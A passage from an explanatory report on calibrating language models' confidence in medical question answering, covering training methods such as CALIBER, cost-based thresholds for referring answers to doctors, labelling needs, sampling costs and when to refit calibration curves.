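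The trained model's excellent ranking of answers by confidence did not carry over to new collections either. On MedXpertQA, its AUROC was close to chance, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Training did make it far less overconfident on these expert-level questions, and its Brier score of 0.257 was much better than the untrained model's 0.617. But it would have scored better still, at 0.179, by giving every answer a confidence equal to its 23.4% accuracy.

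Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty, because a model can learn only from the confidence figures it produces. A developer can add a penalty of (c − z)² to the reward, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three small models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, so low figures rarely earned a reward, even when low confidence was warranted. During Qwen3-8B's training on mathematics with this penalty, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

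To address this, they first train the model to imitate examples spread over the whole confidence scale. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's averages on eight sets of general questions that differ from the training problems.

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Imitation only | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Imitation alone nearly halved the ECE but made the ranking worse. Adding reinforcement learning improved both. None of the questions were medical. An ECE of 0.182 is also still well above the ECE that Platt scaling achieved on medical images, though the tasks differ.

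*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. The target for the first figure is the model's success rate on the problem, and the target for the second is whether that particular attempt succeeded. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the first target is 0.75 in every attempt, while the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two.

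CALIBER has a model state its confidence before and after reasoning. On mathematics problems, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that asked for confidence only once. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. CALIBER has not been tested on medical problems, but a hospital could use the first confidence figure to decide whether to send a case straight to a doctor, before the model does any reasoning. The difference between the two figures would show how much the reasoning had raised the model's confidence, but not whether the rise was justified.

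### Choosing which answers to refer

With calibrated confidence, a hospital can set its referral threshold from costs. Suppose a doctor's check costs r, an unchecked wrong answer costs L, and the doctor catches every error. Accepting an answer with confidence p costs (1 − p) × L on average, so accepting is cheaper than checking when

p > 1 − r / L.

If a wrong answer costs three times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.67. In the Platt example, the hospital would accept the unanimous answers, which have a corrected confidence of 0.71, and refer the rest to a doctor. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much, the threshold is 0.95 and the hospital would refer every answer.

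A hospital with a fixed amount of doctors' time can refer the answers ranked lowest by confidence to doctors, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether the rest are safe to accept.

Checking the error rate among accepted answers requires more labelled cases than fitting the curve. Byun and colleagues found that 100 to 200 labelled examples were usually enough for their correction with the hallucination score, and that even 10 to 25 gave most of the benefit. But to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a hospital needs to check about 60 accepted answers and find no errors. If only one answer in five passes the threshold, that takes about 300 labelled cases, and more if any accepted answers are wrong.

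### The cost of more samples

Applying a fitted curve takes almost no computation. Nearly all the computation goes into producing the raw score, and generating reasoned samples takes the most. On open questions, the hallucination score adds 162 tokens to the 72 that Byun and colleagues' models wrote for ten direct answers.

Drawing more than 10 to 20 samples is rarely worthwhile, since 100 samples improved calibration and ranking only slightly in the smaller models. For multiple-choice questions, a sensible first step is to recalibrate the token probability of a direct answer, which requires no extra generated text. Voting is worth using only if it does better than this on the hospital's own labelled cases.

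### When to fit the curve again

A fitted curve describes one model used in one way on one kind of case. The effect of "Wait" had opposite signs in different models, so a curve fitted to one model may not fit another. A new prompt can also make the curve inaccurate, since worked examples moved the mean confidence of Gemma and MedGemma in opposite directions.

Changing the number of samples also changes what an agreement rate means. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 33% of the time, but 20 samples will do so only about 1% of the time. Unanimity among 20 samples is therefore much stronger evidence that the model gives the same answer consistently, and a calibration curve fitted to five samples would be wrong for 20.

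A change in the patients is harder to notice because the software stays the same. Byun and colleagues found that their correction with the hallucination score worked about as well when they fitted it on one image collection and tested it on another, but all three collections consisted largely of radiology images. Lee and colleagues' correction for MedJev, fitted on one set of exam questions, made calibration worse on two others.

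A hospital can watch for such changes by comparing confidence with accuracy in recent cases. Doctors also need to check a random sample of the accepted answers, because they will miss the confident errors if they check only answers below the threshold.
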